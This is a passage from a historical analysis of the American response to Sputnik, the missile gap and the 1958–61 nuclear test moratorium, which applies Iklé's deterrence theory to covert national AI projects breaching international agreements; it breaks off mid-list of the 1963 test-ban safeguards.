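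| National defence, total outlays | 45,430 (380,000) | 46,815 (380,000) | 49,015 (390,000) | 48,130 (380,000) | 49,601 (390,000) |

The NSF row comes from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The approximate conversions in the other rows use that report's price index. The research row comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations for research and development, by type of R&D*, and the defence totals come from the federal budget's historical tables. The loan amounts come from Peterson and appear to be ceilings set by the act, so the government may have paid out less. Missiles have no row because the services paid for them out of research, procurement and construction budgets.

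After Sputnik, the NSF's appropriation rose by a factor of 2.65 in one year, or 2.6 after inflation. Popular accounts often say it tripled, while Blevins more carefully writes "nearly triple". Only the education part tripled, from $19.2 million to $61.3 million in NSF accounts. Congress also became more willing to fund the NSF's requests. It appropriated $52 million of the $65 million requested for fiscal 1958 and $138 million of the $140 million requested for fiscal 1959.

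Another common claim, that federal research and development spending doubled in four years, is correct. Obligations grew 2.3-fold between fiscal 1957 and fiscal 1961, or about 2.1-fold after inflation. But they had also doubled in the four years before Sputnik, from $1.9 billion to $3.9 billion. At that pace they would have reached about $8.1 billion in fiscal 1961, only $1 billion less than the actual total.

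That estimate may be too low, because growth was slowing before Sputnik could have had much effect. Obligations rose by 32 per cent in fiscal 1957 and 16 per cent in fiscal 1958, then by 46 per cent in fiscal 1959. If the 16 per cent rate had continued, the total for fiscal 1961 would have been about $7.2 billion, and the excess nearly $2 billion. By these rough measures, most of the doubling would have happened without Sputnik. The evidence for a surge is stronger in basic research, meaning research with no immediate application, which tripled from $262 million to $815 million over the same four years.

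Another federal table, *Summary of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*, shows the total doubling in one year, from $3.2 billion in fiscal 1958 to $6.4 billion in fiscal 1959. That increase is probably wrong. Outlays are payments and obligations are commitments to pay. Since payments usually follow commitments, outlays should not have risen twice as fast as obligations. Most of the increase comes from the Defense Department, whose figure rose from $2.2 billion to $4.95 billion, probably because the department began counting more of its spending as research. NASA's row in the table above has no such break.

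Sputnik produced a surge in funding for space and science, but total defence spending barely grew after inflation. It rose by $2.2 billion in fiscal 1959 and fell back slightly the year after. *Eisenhower for Our Time* attributes an increase of about $2 billion to Sputnik, the Gaither report and Democratic claims that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. That was between 4 and 5 per cent of the defence budget. By contrast, actual defence spending more than tripled within two years of the invasion of South Korea.

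### Missile programmes that were already under way

Nearly all the missiles that Americans associate with the race after Sputnik were in development before it. The Air Force was working on two intercontinental missiles, Atlas and Titan, and a medium-range missile, Thor. The Army had its own medium-range missile, Jupiter, and the Navy was developing Polaris for launch from submarines. Spending on missiles had risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957.

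An Air Force directive of December 1955 already called for 120 missiles on three bases by January 1960, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years’ Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*. In January 1956 the government gave medium-range missiles the same priority as long-range ones. Von Braun had good reason to ask for more money, but he told critics that the problem dated from 1945 to 1951, when the United States had done almost nothing on ballistic missiles. He thought the country could never make up that lost time.

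After Sputnik, the government could pay for more missiles or for earlier delivery of missiles it had already designed. Eisenhower doubted that buying many more at once was wise, because he expected solid-fuelled missiles such as Polaris and the Air Force's Minuteman to make the first generation obsolete. Those earlier missiles used liquid fuel, which crews had to load just before launch. British planners had a similar problem in 1935, when a larger order would mostly have bought biplanes. In both cases, the state could have spent more money sooner on weapons that would be of little use a few years later.

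Shanahan (2014), in *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, disputes the usual view that Eisenhower's space policy was merely a response to Sputnik. Work on the reconnaissance satellite supports this argument, since the Air Force had started it before Sputnik's launch and Eisenhower was more interested in photographing the Soviet Union than in exploring space. Eisenhower even thought the Soviets had helped him, because no country protested when Sputnik passed overhead, which made it harder to object later to an American satellite doing the same. But Shanahan's argument fits the military programme better than it fits NASA, a civilian agency that Eisenhower initially opposed.

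### Why Eisenhower gave way

Eisenhower had better information than his critics. American U-2 aircraft had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and the pictures showed that the Soviets were still testing intercontinental missiles and had not prepared to deploy them. He believed the Soviets were a few months ahead at most. American bombers could still reach Soviet targets, and he did not think the bombers were in danger of a surprise attack.

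Eisenhower could not say so in public without revealing the U-2 flights. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, suggested revealing them, but Eisenhower refused because doing so would have jeopardised them. The public therefore knew about the Soviet success but not about the photographs that put it in perspective. Secret intelligence can make a government calmer than its voters, and the government then has trouble explaining why it is doing so little.

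Eisenhower also feared for the economy. He argued that years of heavy military spending would require taxes and controls that could turn the country into a "garrison state". When the Gaither committee presented its plan, he remarked that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt all of it, regardless of the effect on its people. The historian David Snead has criticised the committee for never asking how likely a Soviet attack was.

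Many of the people who pressed for more spending were sincerely alarmed, but they also had something to gain. Senators Stuart Symington and Lyndon Johnson both hoped for the Democratic presidential nomination in 1960. Symington blamed the president's thrift for Soviet superiority in missiles, and Johnson opened hearings on the satellite and missile programmes on 25 November. The Army wanted permission to launch its own rocket. Scientists and defence companies could expect more grants and contracts, and newspapers had a true and frightening story to print.

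Ordinary Americans seem to have been less frightened than the newspapers suggested. The pollster Claude Robinson found that 95 per cent had heard of Sputnik but 40 per cent had dismissed it without serious thought. About 80 per cent thought the United States was at least level with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. Eisenhower's approval did fall from 79 per cent in January 1957 to 57 per cent in November, but the economy was weak and he had just sent troops to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas. Robinson concluded that Sputnik had not hurt his popularity. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues that politicians and journalists created most of the crisis. If he is right, a reason for legislators to act and an event that everybody has heard of may be enough to produce a surge, even without a terrified public.

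Eisenhower gave way to some of the demands made after Sputnik. He accepted about $2 billion more for defence, although the Gaither committee had asked for at least $3 billion a year. On education, he got loans instead of scholarships. He proposed NASA after Killian convinced him. He did not want a council to advise on space policy, but he let Johnson add one to get the bill through quickly. A more frightened president, or one less trusted on military matters, might well have spent much more.

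### Exposure moved money that intelligence had not

The U.S. government had known for months that a Soviet satellite was coming, but it did not let the Army launch one with its own rocket and had no plans for a civilian space agency. Within a year of the public learning that the Soviet satellite was in orbit, Congress passed the bill for NASA and a federal education act, and approved nearly all of the NSF's funding request.

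Missiles are a partial exception. Eisenhower had raised missile spending to $1.4 billion before any public alarm, mostly through the existing defence budget. A government can do a good deal this way when it already has the programmes and the money. It is much harder to create agencies or fund things that Congress has refused for years, and exposure was the main reason the United States managed to do so after Sputnik. A state that discovered a covert AI project but kept quiet to protect a source would therefore give up some of the mobilization that the cheater ought to fear.

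Sputnik was unusually easy to expose. Soviet leaders wanted everyone to know about it, and receivers on the ground could readily pick up its signals. Congress did not have to rely on the CIA to know that the satellite existed, as legislators might have to with hidden AI chips.

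## 1957–1969: whether the response overtook the Soviet Union

By the end of 1962 the United States had nearly seven times as many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) as the Soviet Union, and in July 1969 it landed the first two men on the Moon. People often cite both as evidence that Sputnik hurt the Soviet Union by alarming a richer rival. But the missiles came from programmes older than Sputnik, and President Kennedy decided to pursue the landing three and a half years after it.

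### A real lead in rockets

The Soviet R-7, which American analysts called the SS-6, made its first successful ICBM flight in August 1957 and launched Sputnik a few weeks later. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history Parkinson and Potter wrote for the CIA, puts the R-7's thrust at one million pounds. The American Atlas ICBM had a little over a third of that, and the Jupiter-C that launched Explorer 1 had less than a tenth. The United States first flew a more powerful rocket, Saturn I, in October 1961, and used it in January 1964 to orbit more weight than any Soviet rocket had. The Soviet lead in lifting power therefore lasted four to six years.

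The R-7's size partly reflected Soviet technical weakness. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, Soviet engineers could not yet miniaturise their instruments or make lightweight alloys, so they needed a powerful rocket to lift anything useful. Their guidance systems were also behind American ones. The R-7 was an excellent space launcher but a poor weapon, because its super-cooled propellant could not stay in the missile for long and each site needed enormous support facilities.

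American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few R-7s and wait for a smaller missile. The Soviet Union put four launchers at Plesetsk, in northern Russia. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, admitted years later that the R-7 had been "only a symbolic counterthreat", according to Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned history website.

The Soviet lead in testing did not become a lead in deployment. The first Atlas went on alert on 31 October 1959, according to *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997). That was two months before the date American intelligence assumed for the first operational Soviet ICBMs.

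### The missile gap

Many Americans believed the opposite. In 1959 Secretary of Defense McElroy testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a National Security Agency recollection, describes press reports that credited the Soviets with hundreds of operational launchers and the United States with none. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

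In fact the United States was ahead in every year. The table gives estimates of operational ICBM launchers at the end of each year.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 6 | 0 |
| 1960 | 12 | 4 |
| 1961 | 57 | 10 |
| 1962 | 203 | 30 |
| 1963 | 597 | 80 |
| 1964 | 907 | 180 |
| 1965 | 854 | 225 |
| 1966 | 1,004 | 333 |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 701 |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 909 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,053 |

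The Soviet figures are less certain than the American ones, as Norris and Cochran warn. Parkinson and Potter give slightly higher numbers: 38 launchers in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. An American estimate from October 1963 gives 105 to 120 (Office of the Historian, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, 1963). These differences don't change which side was ahead.

The official estimates had been far too high. In February 1960 the intelligence agencies jointly projected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961. In June 1961 they reduced the figure to 50–100, although the Army and Navy thought there were only "a few" and the Air Force at least 120. In September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961) lowered the estimate again, to 10–25, while the Air Force still argued for about 50. Parkinson and Potter give the true number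 of launchers as four.

The analysts were wrong mainly because they did not know that the Soviet Union had decided to limit the R-7. They saw repeated tests of the missile and assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy it. There was some evidence against this assumption. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace and was not a crash effort.

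Roland Inlow, one of the CIA's senior missile analysts, thought a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find signs of activity on that scale. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing it. Neither side could settle the argument, because U-2 aircraft had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to look at suspected missile sites, and the flights stopped.

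The United States learned whether the missile gap was real from its first photographic satellites, which returned usable pictures from August 1960, and from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British. Penkovsky reported in May 1961 that the gap was a hoax. By that summer, satellites had photographed more than half of the areas where ICBM sites were most likely, and the pictures had ruled out many suspected sites.

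### How Khrushchev's boasts helped to create the gap

Days after Sputnik, Khrushchev told the New York Times that only technically ignorant people could still doubt that his country had an ICBM. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of them. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact, even though the agency had little new evidence of its own. American officials therefore could not have used the paper as an independent check on his claim.

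Khrushchev's son Sergei later recalled asking his father how he could claim to be turning out missiles like sausages when the country had only two or three. Khrushchev answered that what mattered was for the Americans to believe it, because that would prevent an attack. He used the boast to make up for a weakness, and it worked for a time. But a rival that believes such a boast can also build missiles of its own.

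The bluff ended in the autumn of 1961. The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the idea of a missile gap, published the main point of the new estimate four days after it was completed. In October the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States was stronger. A year later Khrushchev tried to place medium-range missiles, which he had in large numbers, in Cuba, where they could reach American cities. The shortage of Soviet ICBMs was probably one of his reasons.

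### How much of the American build-up the gap explains

Atlas and Titan, the first American ICBMs, would have existed without Sputnik or the gap, so the gap's effect should be clearer in what Kennedy added. Eisenhower's last budget planned for about 540 Minuteman missiles and 19 Polaris submarines. In March 1961, Kennedy asked for more submarines and greater capacity to produce Minuteman, and the force eventually reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines. That is about 800 more missiles than Eisenhower had planned, counting 16 on each extra submarine, although Eisenhower's successor might have enlarged the plan even without the gap.

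It is less clear that Kennedy built the missiles because he believed in the gap. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the common story that officials kept Kennedy uninformed until he became president. In February 1961 his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House disowned the remark. Kennedy also kept most of the build-up after the September estimate. He had promised it to voters, the Air Force wanted more, and nobody could be sure how many missiles the Soviets would build next. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would have built a smaller force if it had known more about Soviet plans.

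The overestimate therefore probably helped start the surge, while politics and uncertainty about the future kept it going after the estimate fell. Kristensen (2009) calls such estimates "combustible fuel" for advocates of new weapons on both sides. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the missile gap helped set patterns in the arms race that lasted throughout the Cold War.

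A large Soviet build-up had almost eliminated the American lead in ICBM numbers by 1969, and American analysts, who had once overestimated Soviet numbers, now tended to underestimate them, as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges.

### Space firsts and the race to the Moon

In space the Soviet Union was really ahead, and for longer.

| Achievement | Soviet Union | United States |
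|---|---|---|
| Satellite in orbit | October 1957 | January 1958 |
| Probe hits the Moon | September 1959 | April 1962 |
| Person in orbit | April 1961 | February 1962 |
| Spacewalk | March 1965 | June 1965 |
| Probe lands softly on the Moon | February 1966 | June 1966 |
| Two spacecraft dock | October 1967 | March 1966 |
| Crew orbits the Moon | never | December 1968 |
| Crew lands on the Moon | never | July 1969 |

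The gaps in the early rows are mostly short, but a state only a few months behind can still come second for years if its rival keeps advancing. The United States began to overtake the Soviet Union in crewed flight in about 1965, eight years after Sputnik, when crews of its two-man Gemini spacecraft practised the orbital rendezvous that a Moon landing would require.

Eisenhower had not wanted a race to the Moon. In December 1960 his science advisers told him that a landing could cost $26–38 billion on top of the money for earlier flights, and he declined to pay for it. Kennedy was cautious too. In March 1961 he gave NASA more money for large rockets but put off a decision on crewed flights beyond Mercury, the programme to put the first Americans into space.

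Two embarrassments in the following month changed Kennedy's mind. On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, and on 17 April Cuban exiles backed by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs and were defeated within three days. On 20 April Kennedy asked his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, to find a space programme with dramatic results in which the United States could win.

Wernher von Braun, by then at NASA, replied that the Soviets might well be first to put a laboratory in orbit, because their existing rockets could probably do it. He thought the United States had a much better chance of being first to land people on the Moon, because that would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as anything the Soviets had, so both countries would have to build a new one. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a landing before the end of the decade.

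In terms of the catch-up formula, Kennedy chose a goal so distant that the Soviet head start hardly mattered. A ten-month lead matters much less in an eight-year race than in a one-year race. Kennedy could choose a distant goal because nothing forced him to compete for nearer ones. A government that discovers a covert AI project would not have that choice if the project were already close to its goal.

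The surge that followed was much larger than the one in 1958. NASA's spending rose roughly eightfold between 1961 and 1966, to $5.9 billion, which was more than 4 per cent of all federal spending. Saturn V, the rocket that carried the crews to the Moon, first flew in November 1967.

In the race to the Moon, the Soviet Union was the responding state, and it never caught up. Its late response helped the United States. Soviet leaders did not approve a landing programme until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, and they divided the money and the work among competing design bureaus. Their Moon rocket, the N1, failed on its first two flights, in February and July 1969.

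### What would have happened without Sputnik

If Sputnik had failed, the United States would probably have launched the first satellite in early 1958. Its satellite and missile programmes were already under way, and the Air Force had begun work on the very large engine that later powered Saturn V. Sputnik therefore explains little about the hardware itself.

Historians who emphasise Sputnik are mostly writing about institutions. Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, says in Popular Science's *NASA almost never came to be* that the United States would certainly have been active in space without pressure from Johnson and his allies, but would probably not have created a separate civilian agency, "at least not yet". He thinks Sputnik gave an opportunity to people who had wanted such changes for years but lacked the political means. Walter McDougall, in his 1985 history of the space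 age, goes further, arguing that Sputnik led the American government to take permanent charge of technological change.

The historian Robert Divine thinks Eisenhower's restraint after Sputnik was wise, but blames him for failing to convince Americans that they were safe. If Divine is right, the American response to the same launch might have been smaller under a more persuasive president.

Apollo depended on Sputnik, but Sputnik was not enough to cause it. Without Sputnik, there might have been no NASA to carry out Kennedy's plan and no contest for prestige in which Gagarin's flight counted as a defeat. But Eisenhower would not pay for a Moon landing, and neither would Kennedy until Gagarin's flight embarrassed the United States a second time. The response delay was therefore a few months if measured to the creation of the new agencies, or three and a half years if measured to the surge that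 took the country to the Moon.

### Whether Soviet leaders foresaw the reaction

Pravda, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party, reported Sputnik on 5 October 1957 in a short, dry article in the right-hand column of its front page. It gave the launch the whole front page only after the New York Times had made it the main story, according to Popular Science. Pravda's editors probably did not expect the launch to transform the Cold War, since they first gave it only a single column.

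Later testimony fits this. Boris Chertok, one of the programme's senior engineers, recalled fifty years later that he and his colleagues understood what they had done only after four or five days, when they saw how the rest of the world had reacted. Sergei Khrushchev remembered that his father was pleased by the news but treated it as one more Soviet success. Both men gave their accounts long afterwards, and neither account shows what the whole leadership thought.

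Soviet officials wanted the prestige of being first. Donald Quarles, the American deputy secretary of defense, told the National Security Council that this had been the main aim of their satellite programme. But there is little sign that anyone in Moscow had considered that the United States might spend billions of dollars in reply, and a response they did not foresee cannot have deterred them.

Khrushchev's behaviour afterwards gives less reason to hope that fear of a surge will restrain a cheater. By February 1959 he could see that Congress had created NASA and was arguing over missiles, but he still announced that his factories were mass-producing ICBMs. He either misjudged how far the Americans would go or valued the immediate benefits more than avoiding their response.

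### Why Sputnik is an imperfect guide

Sputnik was an open launch that broke no agreement, and Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet missile force, so the Americans mostly overestimated it. A state with a covert AI project would try to hide the project or make it look small. Its rival could easily underestimate the project, as the naval powers underestimated Japan's battleships, and then respond too weakly.

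The United States had also never stopped working on rockets. Before the response, it was advancing at close to the Soviet pace, so it lost little ground while deciding what to do. A state that had kept an agreement to halt AI training would fall further behind every month until it restarted.

The United States was also richer. American officials thought the Soviet economy was less than half the size of their own, and the United States could pay for Apollo and a thousand Minuteman missiles at the same time. A Soviet leader who started the same contest had to pay for it from a much smaller economy. If the state that cheated on an AI agreement had more chips and money than its rival, exposure might alarm the rival just as much but lead to a much weaker surge.

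Most importantly, being first in space did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. At the end of 1957 the United States had about 1,600 nuclear bombers, and the Soviet Union had a few dozen that could reach American territory. No satellite could change that balance quickly, and no Soviet first in space gave Moscow a way to stop the American programme. The United States could therefore come second for eight years and still win the contest it cared about most.

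## 1958–1963: the test moratorium and the theory of response to violations

The Soviet return to nuclear testing in 1961 resembles a covert AI project more closely than Sputnik does. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Each announced its own pause, without a treaty or inspections, and the moratorium lasted almost three years. Then the Soviet Union, which had been preparing in secret, set off dozens of explosions in nine weeks.

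During the pause, experts worked mainly on how to detect violations. According to *Policing A Nuclear Test Ban*, a declassified CIA article, scientists from both sides had agreed in Geneva to look for sound waves, radioactive debris, seismic waves and radio signals, and had recommended a worldwide control system. *Arms Inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962) reports that the largest American research investment in arms control was Project Vela, which studied ways of detecting tests and had a budget of $60 million in one year.

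### Iklé's argument

Fred Charles Iklé of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, thought this effort left out half the problem. He made his argument in the 1960 memorandum that distinguished restoration from surge, then for a wider audience in the Foreign Affairs article *After Detection—What?* (1961). His main example was the proposed test ban. He later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

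Iklé's central claim was that the risk of detection deters a government from cheating only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. The government will therefore consider how its rival would react as well as whether its rival would find out. In a passage Roberts quotes, Iklé warned that detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

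A simple inequality expresses the point. Let *p* be the probability of detection and *q* the probability that the injured state responds effectively once it knows. Let *G* be what the violator gains if no effective response comes, and *K* what it loses if one does, both compared with keeping the agreement. On average, cheating pays if

(1 − pq)G > pqK, or equivalently pq < G / (G + K).

If *K* equals *G*, cheating is worthwhile unless *pq* is at least one half. Suppose inspectors catch nine violations in ten, but the rival responds effectively to only half of those. Then *pq* is 0.45, and cheating is still worthwhile. Perfect inspection would raise *pq* only to 0.5, where the violator breaks even. If inspectors still caught nine in ten but the rival responded effectively to eight in ten of those, *pq* would be 0.72. A later study, *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site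 Inspections* (1989), uses a similar framework, in which inspections affect both the chance of detection and the value of evasion to the evader.

Iklé discussed four consequences that a violator might fear: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and measures that go further.

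He expected little from world opinion. Foreign governments and newspapers might protest, but somebody would have to turn their anger into political or military changes that hurt the violator, and do so before the anger faded. "One reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short," he wrote. International organisations could help sustain the will to punish, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses.

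### Why a democracy might not respond

Iklé was not much more hopeful about the injured country. It could impose economic and political sanctions, which would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one. But it would find them hard to sustain, because its government might consider its long-term policies towards the violator more important than countering a violation that had already succeeded. He also thought the public must see the evidence as authoritative and impartial, because a democratic government needs public support to impose penalties.

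The British experience before the Second World War fits this well. In November 1936 Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that he could think of nothing that would have made an election defeat in the early 1930s more certain than announcing that Germany was rearming and Britain must do the same.

Economists and strategists at RAND found other reasons a response might be delayed. Averch (1963), in *Strategic Ambiguity, Asymmetry and Arms Control*, assumed that the Soviet Union would keep knowing more about American forces than the United States knew about Soviet ones, so American reactions would lag behind Soviet actions. Soviet planners could also shift money more easily. He warned that even if an agreement became dangerous, an American withdrawal could cause "violent political difficulties at home and abroad". The rival's leaders might therefore be slow to admit that the agreement had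 failed, which would give a cheater more time.

Later experience gives Iklé's pessimism some support. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, examined four sets of violations, by Germany under Weimar and the Nazis, the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea. The prospect of a response prevented none of them, and only one was resolved peacefully. In three of the four, the violator generally cared much more about cheating than the other side cared about stopping it. All four cases involve cheating, so they cannot show how often fear of a response deters it. Even in these cases, fear of detection and response restrained Weimar Germany and Iraq to some extent.

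### Why restoration may not be enough

Iklé believed that political and economic sanctions would probably fail without military ones. The obvious military response is to resume what the agreement had prohibited, such as testing or rebuilding weapons. Iklé doubted that this would deter much, because a violator could treat it as the worst possible outcome. He summed up the violator's bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even", since the violator gains if nobody detects the violation or manages to respond, and is back where it would have been anyway if the rival restores the balance.

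In the inequality, pure restoration makes *K* equal to the value the violator placed on the agreement itself. A state that wanted both sides to hold back loses something when the restraint ends, but *K* is zero for a state that signed only to slow its rival. For that state, cheating is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of going unanswered.

Unlike Iklé, Roberts describes restoration as a return to the situation before the agreement took effect. The two versions are equivalent for a stockpile that neither side was enlarging. When a technology is advancing quickly, Roberts's version is a much weaker response, because the violator keeps everything it has gained since.

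Iklé therefore put more weight on measures that go beyond restoration. A violation should remove the injured state's doubts about whether its rival is aggressive. The injured state would then stop relying on negotiated restraint and spend more on its forces than it had before. A violator that expected this would have to weigh a short-term gain against a possible long-term reversal. But Iklé wrote that states hoping to deter violations must show their determination to make a "double sacrifice", accepting both a heavier defence burden and the risk of a faster arms race. A democracy that seems unwilling to accept the heavier defence burden will have trouble convincing anyone that it would accept both.

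Lawrence Finkelstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote after the Soviet tests that punishment was the least important reason to respond to a violation. He thought it mattered more to limit what the violator could gain and to correct any imbalance it had created. He suggested matching the response to the seriousness of the violation. If the violation was minor, a government might say nothing in public, quietly take measures against it, and tell the violator privately that it had gained no advantage. If it was serious, the government might commit a similar violation, do more research in fields that the agreement left open, or denounce the agreement. The most extreme violations could even lead to a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Finkelstein added that a government would need unambiguous evidence before it took such risks.

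Iklé wanted to make violators lose more, whereas the American disarmament plan that Finkelstein describes would have limited what they could gain. In April 1962 the United States proposed cutting major weapons by 30 per cent over three years, in annual steps of 10 per cent. If one side cheated in any year, the other would risk a disadvantage of less than 10 per cent. But Finkelstein conceded that some violations would leave no time to repair the damage. If a state had secretly built a missile defence good enough to overturn the nuclear balance, reliable news of it would do its rival little good. Daley (2026) makes much the same point about AI in *Proving the Negative*, writing that an inspection system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has finished and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

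### Schelling, Halperin and the ability to resume

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control* in 1961. They defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive and less costly to prepare for. Daley recalls that they treated it as an enlargement of military strategy. On this view, each side in an agreement between enemies holds back because the other does. Keeping the means to resume the restricted activity is therefore compatible with good faith, and it gives the other side a reason to comply.

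Schelling extended this argument to total disarmament in a 1962 article. He pointed out that states without weapons would still know how to make them, so a crisis could start a race to rearm. Peace would then depend on whether the state that started first could win. He thought it safer if both sides' capacity to rearm was scattered and duplicated enough that a small lead would not be decisive. In the catch-up formula, such capacity shortens the response delay and makes a given head start less useful.

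Averch applied a similar idea to weapons factories. In a footnote, he suggested that spare capacity to produce intercontinental missiles might be as important as a force that could survive an attack. The United States would use that capacity to respond to a rival that was trying to undermine deterrence in peacetime.

Others doubted that any lead would last long enough to matter. Jerome Wiesner, soon to be Kennedy's science adviser, wrote in the foreword to Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960) that neither superpower would lag behind the other for long in any new weapon. He based this on fifteen years in which the Soviet Union had matched each American advance. But both countries had been working as hard as they could throughout, so we can infer little from his observation about a state that had stopped while its rival continued.

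### The Soviet tests of 1961

On 10 July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told a meeting of Soviet nuclear scientists in the Kremlin that tests would resume that autumn. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that he passed Khrushchev a note during the meeting. In it he argued that new tests would endanger the negotiations and mainly benefit the United States, which could use them to improve its weapons. Khrushchev replied in front of everyone that Sakharov should leave politics to the politicians.

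Khrushchev therefore did hear a warning about the American response, whereas no one has shown that he heard one before Sputnik. He went ahead because he wanted to look strong at the height of the Berlin crisis, and because his military and his designers had weapons they wanted to test. A leader in that position may give very little weight to a rival's reaction some months later.

The Soviet government announced its decision to resume testing on 30 August, and the first explosion followed on 1 September. Detection and exposure therefore came almost together, and nobody disputed the evidence. By 4 November the Soviet Union had carried out nearly 60 tests with a combined yield of more than 80 megatons. One test, on 30 October, yielded about 50 megatons and remains the largest man-made explosion.

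The international reaction was about what Iklé had predicted. Leaders of 25 non-aligned countries opened a conference in Belgrade on the day of the first test. Some leaders expressed regret, but the conference did not condemn the Soviet Union, which angered Kennedy. On 27 October the United Nations General Assembly voted 87 to 11 to ask the Soviet Union not to explode the 50-megaton bomb, but the Soviet Union exploded it three days later.

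The moratorium is still a weak example of a broken agreement. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined the pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet government cited the French tests as one of its excuses. A state that broke a ratified treaty with inspections might have met a stronger reaction.

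### Two weeks underground, eight months in the air

The American response ran at two very different speeds.

| Step | Date | Days after the first Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| First American underground test | 15 September 1961 | 14 |
| Kennedy announces preparations for atmospheric tests | 2 November 1961 | 62 |
| Kennedy announces that atmospheric tests will resume | 2 March 1962 | 182 |
| First American atmospheric test | 25 April 1962 | 236 |

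On 3 September Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered Khrushchev an immediate ban on atmospheric tests, without inspections. On 5 September, after further Soviet explosions, Kennedy ordered underground testing to resume. The first test came only ten days later because the Nevada site still had tunnels, equipment and people who knew how to use them. But the ten American tests of 1961 were all small and could not show how a large bomb worked or how a high-altitude explosion would affect radar and missiles.

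Atmospheric tests of large weapons needed a remote island, ships, aircraft and thousands of people. Kennedy did not want fallout in Nevada or a return to the old Pacific sites in the Marshall Islands, which the United States administered for the United Nations. That left Christmas Island, which belonged to Britain. Macmillan disliked the idea, and the two governments did not announce an agreement until February 1962. Meanwhile the military had to assemble a new task force, and the laboratories had to decide what to test.

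Kennedy's reluctance also added to the delay. He hoped to benefit from the anger at the Soviet tests and still wanted a treaty. He let two months pass before he announced any preparations, and waited another four before he committed to testing. But preparations continued while he deliberated, and the first test came less than six months after the November announcement. Most of the delay therefore probably came from the lack of a ready site and task force. An earlier decision might have shortened it by about two months.

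In a television address on 2 March, Kennedy said that the Soviet tests alone had not given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority. But he said they had supplied its laboratories with data that could lead to important advances over the next few years, and that another series without an American reply might change the balance. He promised never to offer "an uninspected moratorium" again.

Once the United States resumed atmospheric testing, it tested rapidly. Its Pacific series, Operation Dominic, consisted of 31 explosions between April and November 1962, with a total yield of about 38 megatons. Including tests in Nevada, the United States set off 96 nuclear explosions in 1962, its highest annual total. The Soviet Union set off 79 that year.

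| Nuclear tests | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 |
| Soviet Union | 16 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 |

Much of the increase in American testing in 1962 made up for tests missed during the moratorium. The United States averaged about 37 tests a year from 1958 to 1962, not far above its total for 1957, so by that measure the response was closer to a return to the earlier pace than to a surge. Still, a few months can matter in a short contest. Between the first Soviet test after the moratorium and the end of 1962, the United States carried out 106 tests and the Soviet Union 138, although the United States was testing faster by the end. Test counts are a crude measure, however, because the two countries were trying to learn different things and the United States had started with better warheads.

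### The safeguards of 1963

Negotiations for a complete ban failed again in early 1963. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that inspections were at issue because seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, and argues that the two numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, rather than the science. The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 5 August avoided the dispute by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

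The American Joint Chiefs of Staff were uneasy even about this treaty. They told the Senate that they could support it if the government adopted four safeguards:

- an active and continuing programme of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly, if national security required it or the Soviet Union broke the treaty;
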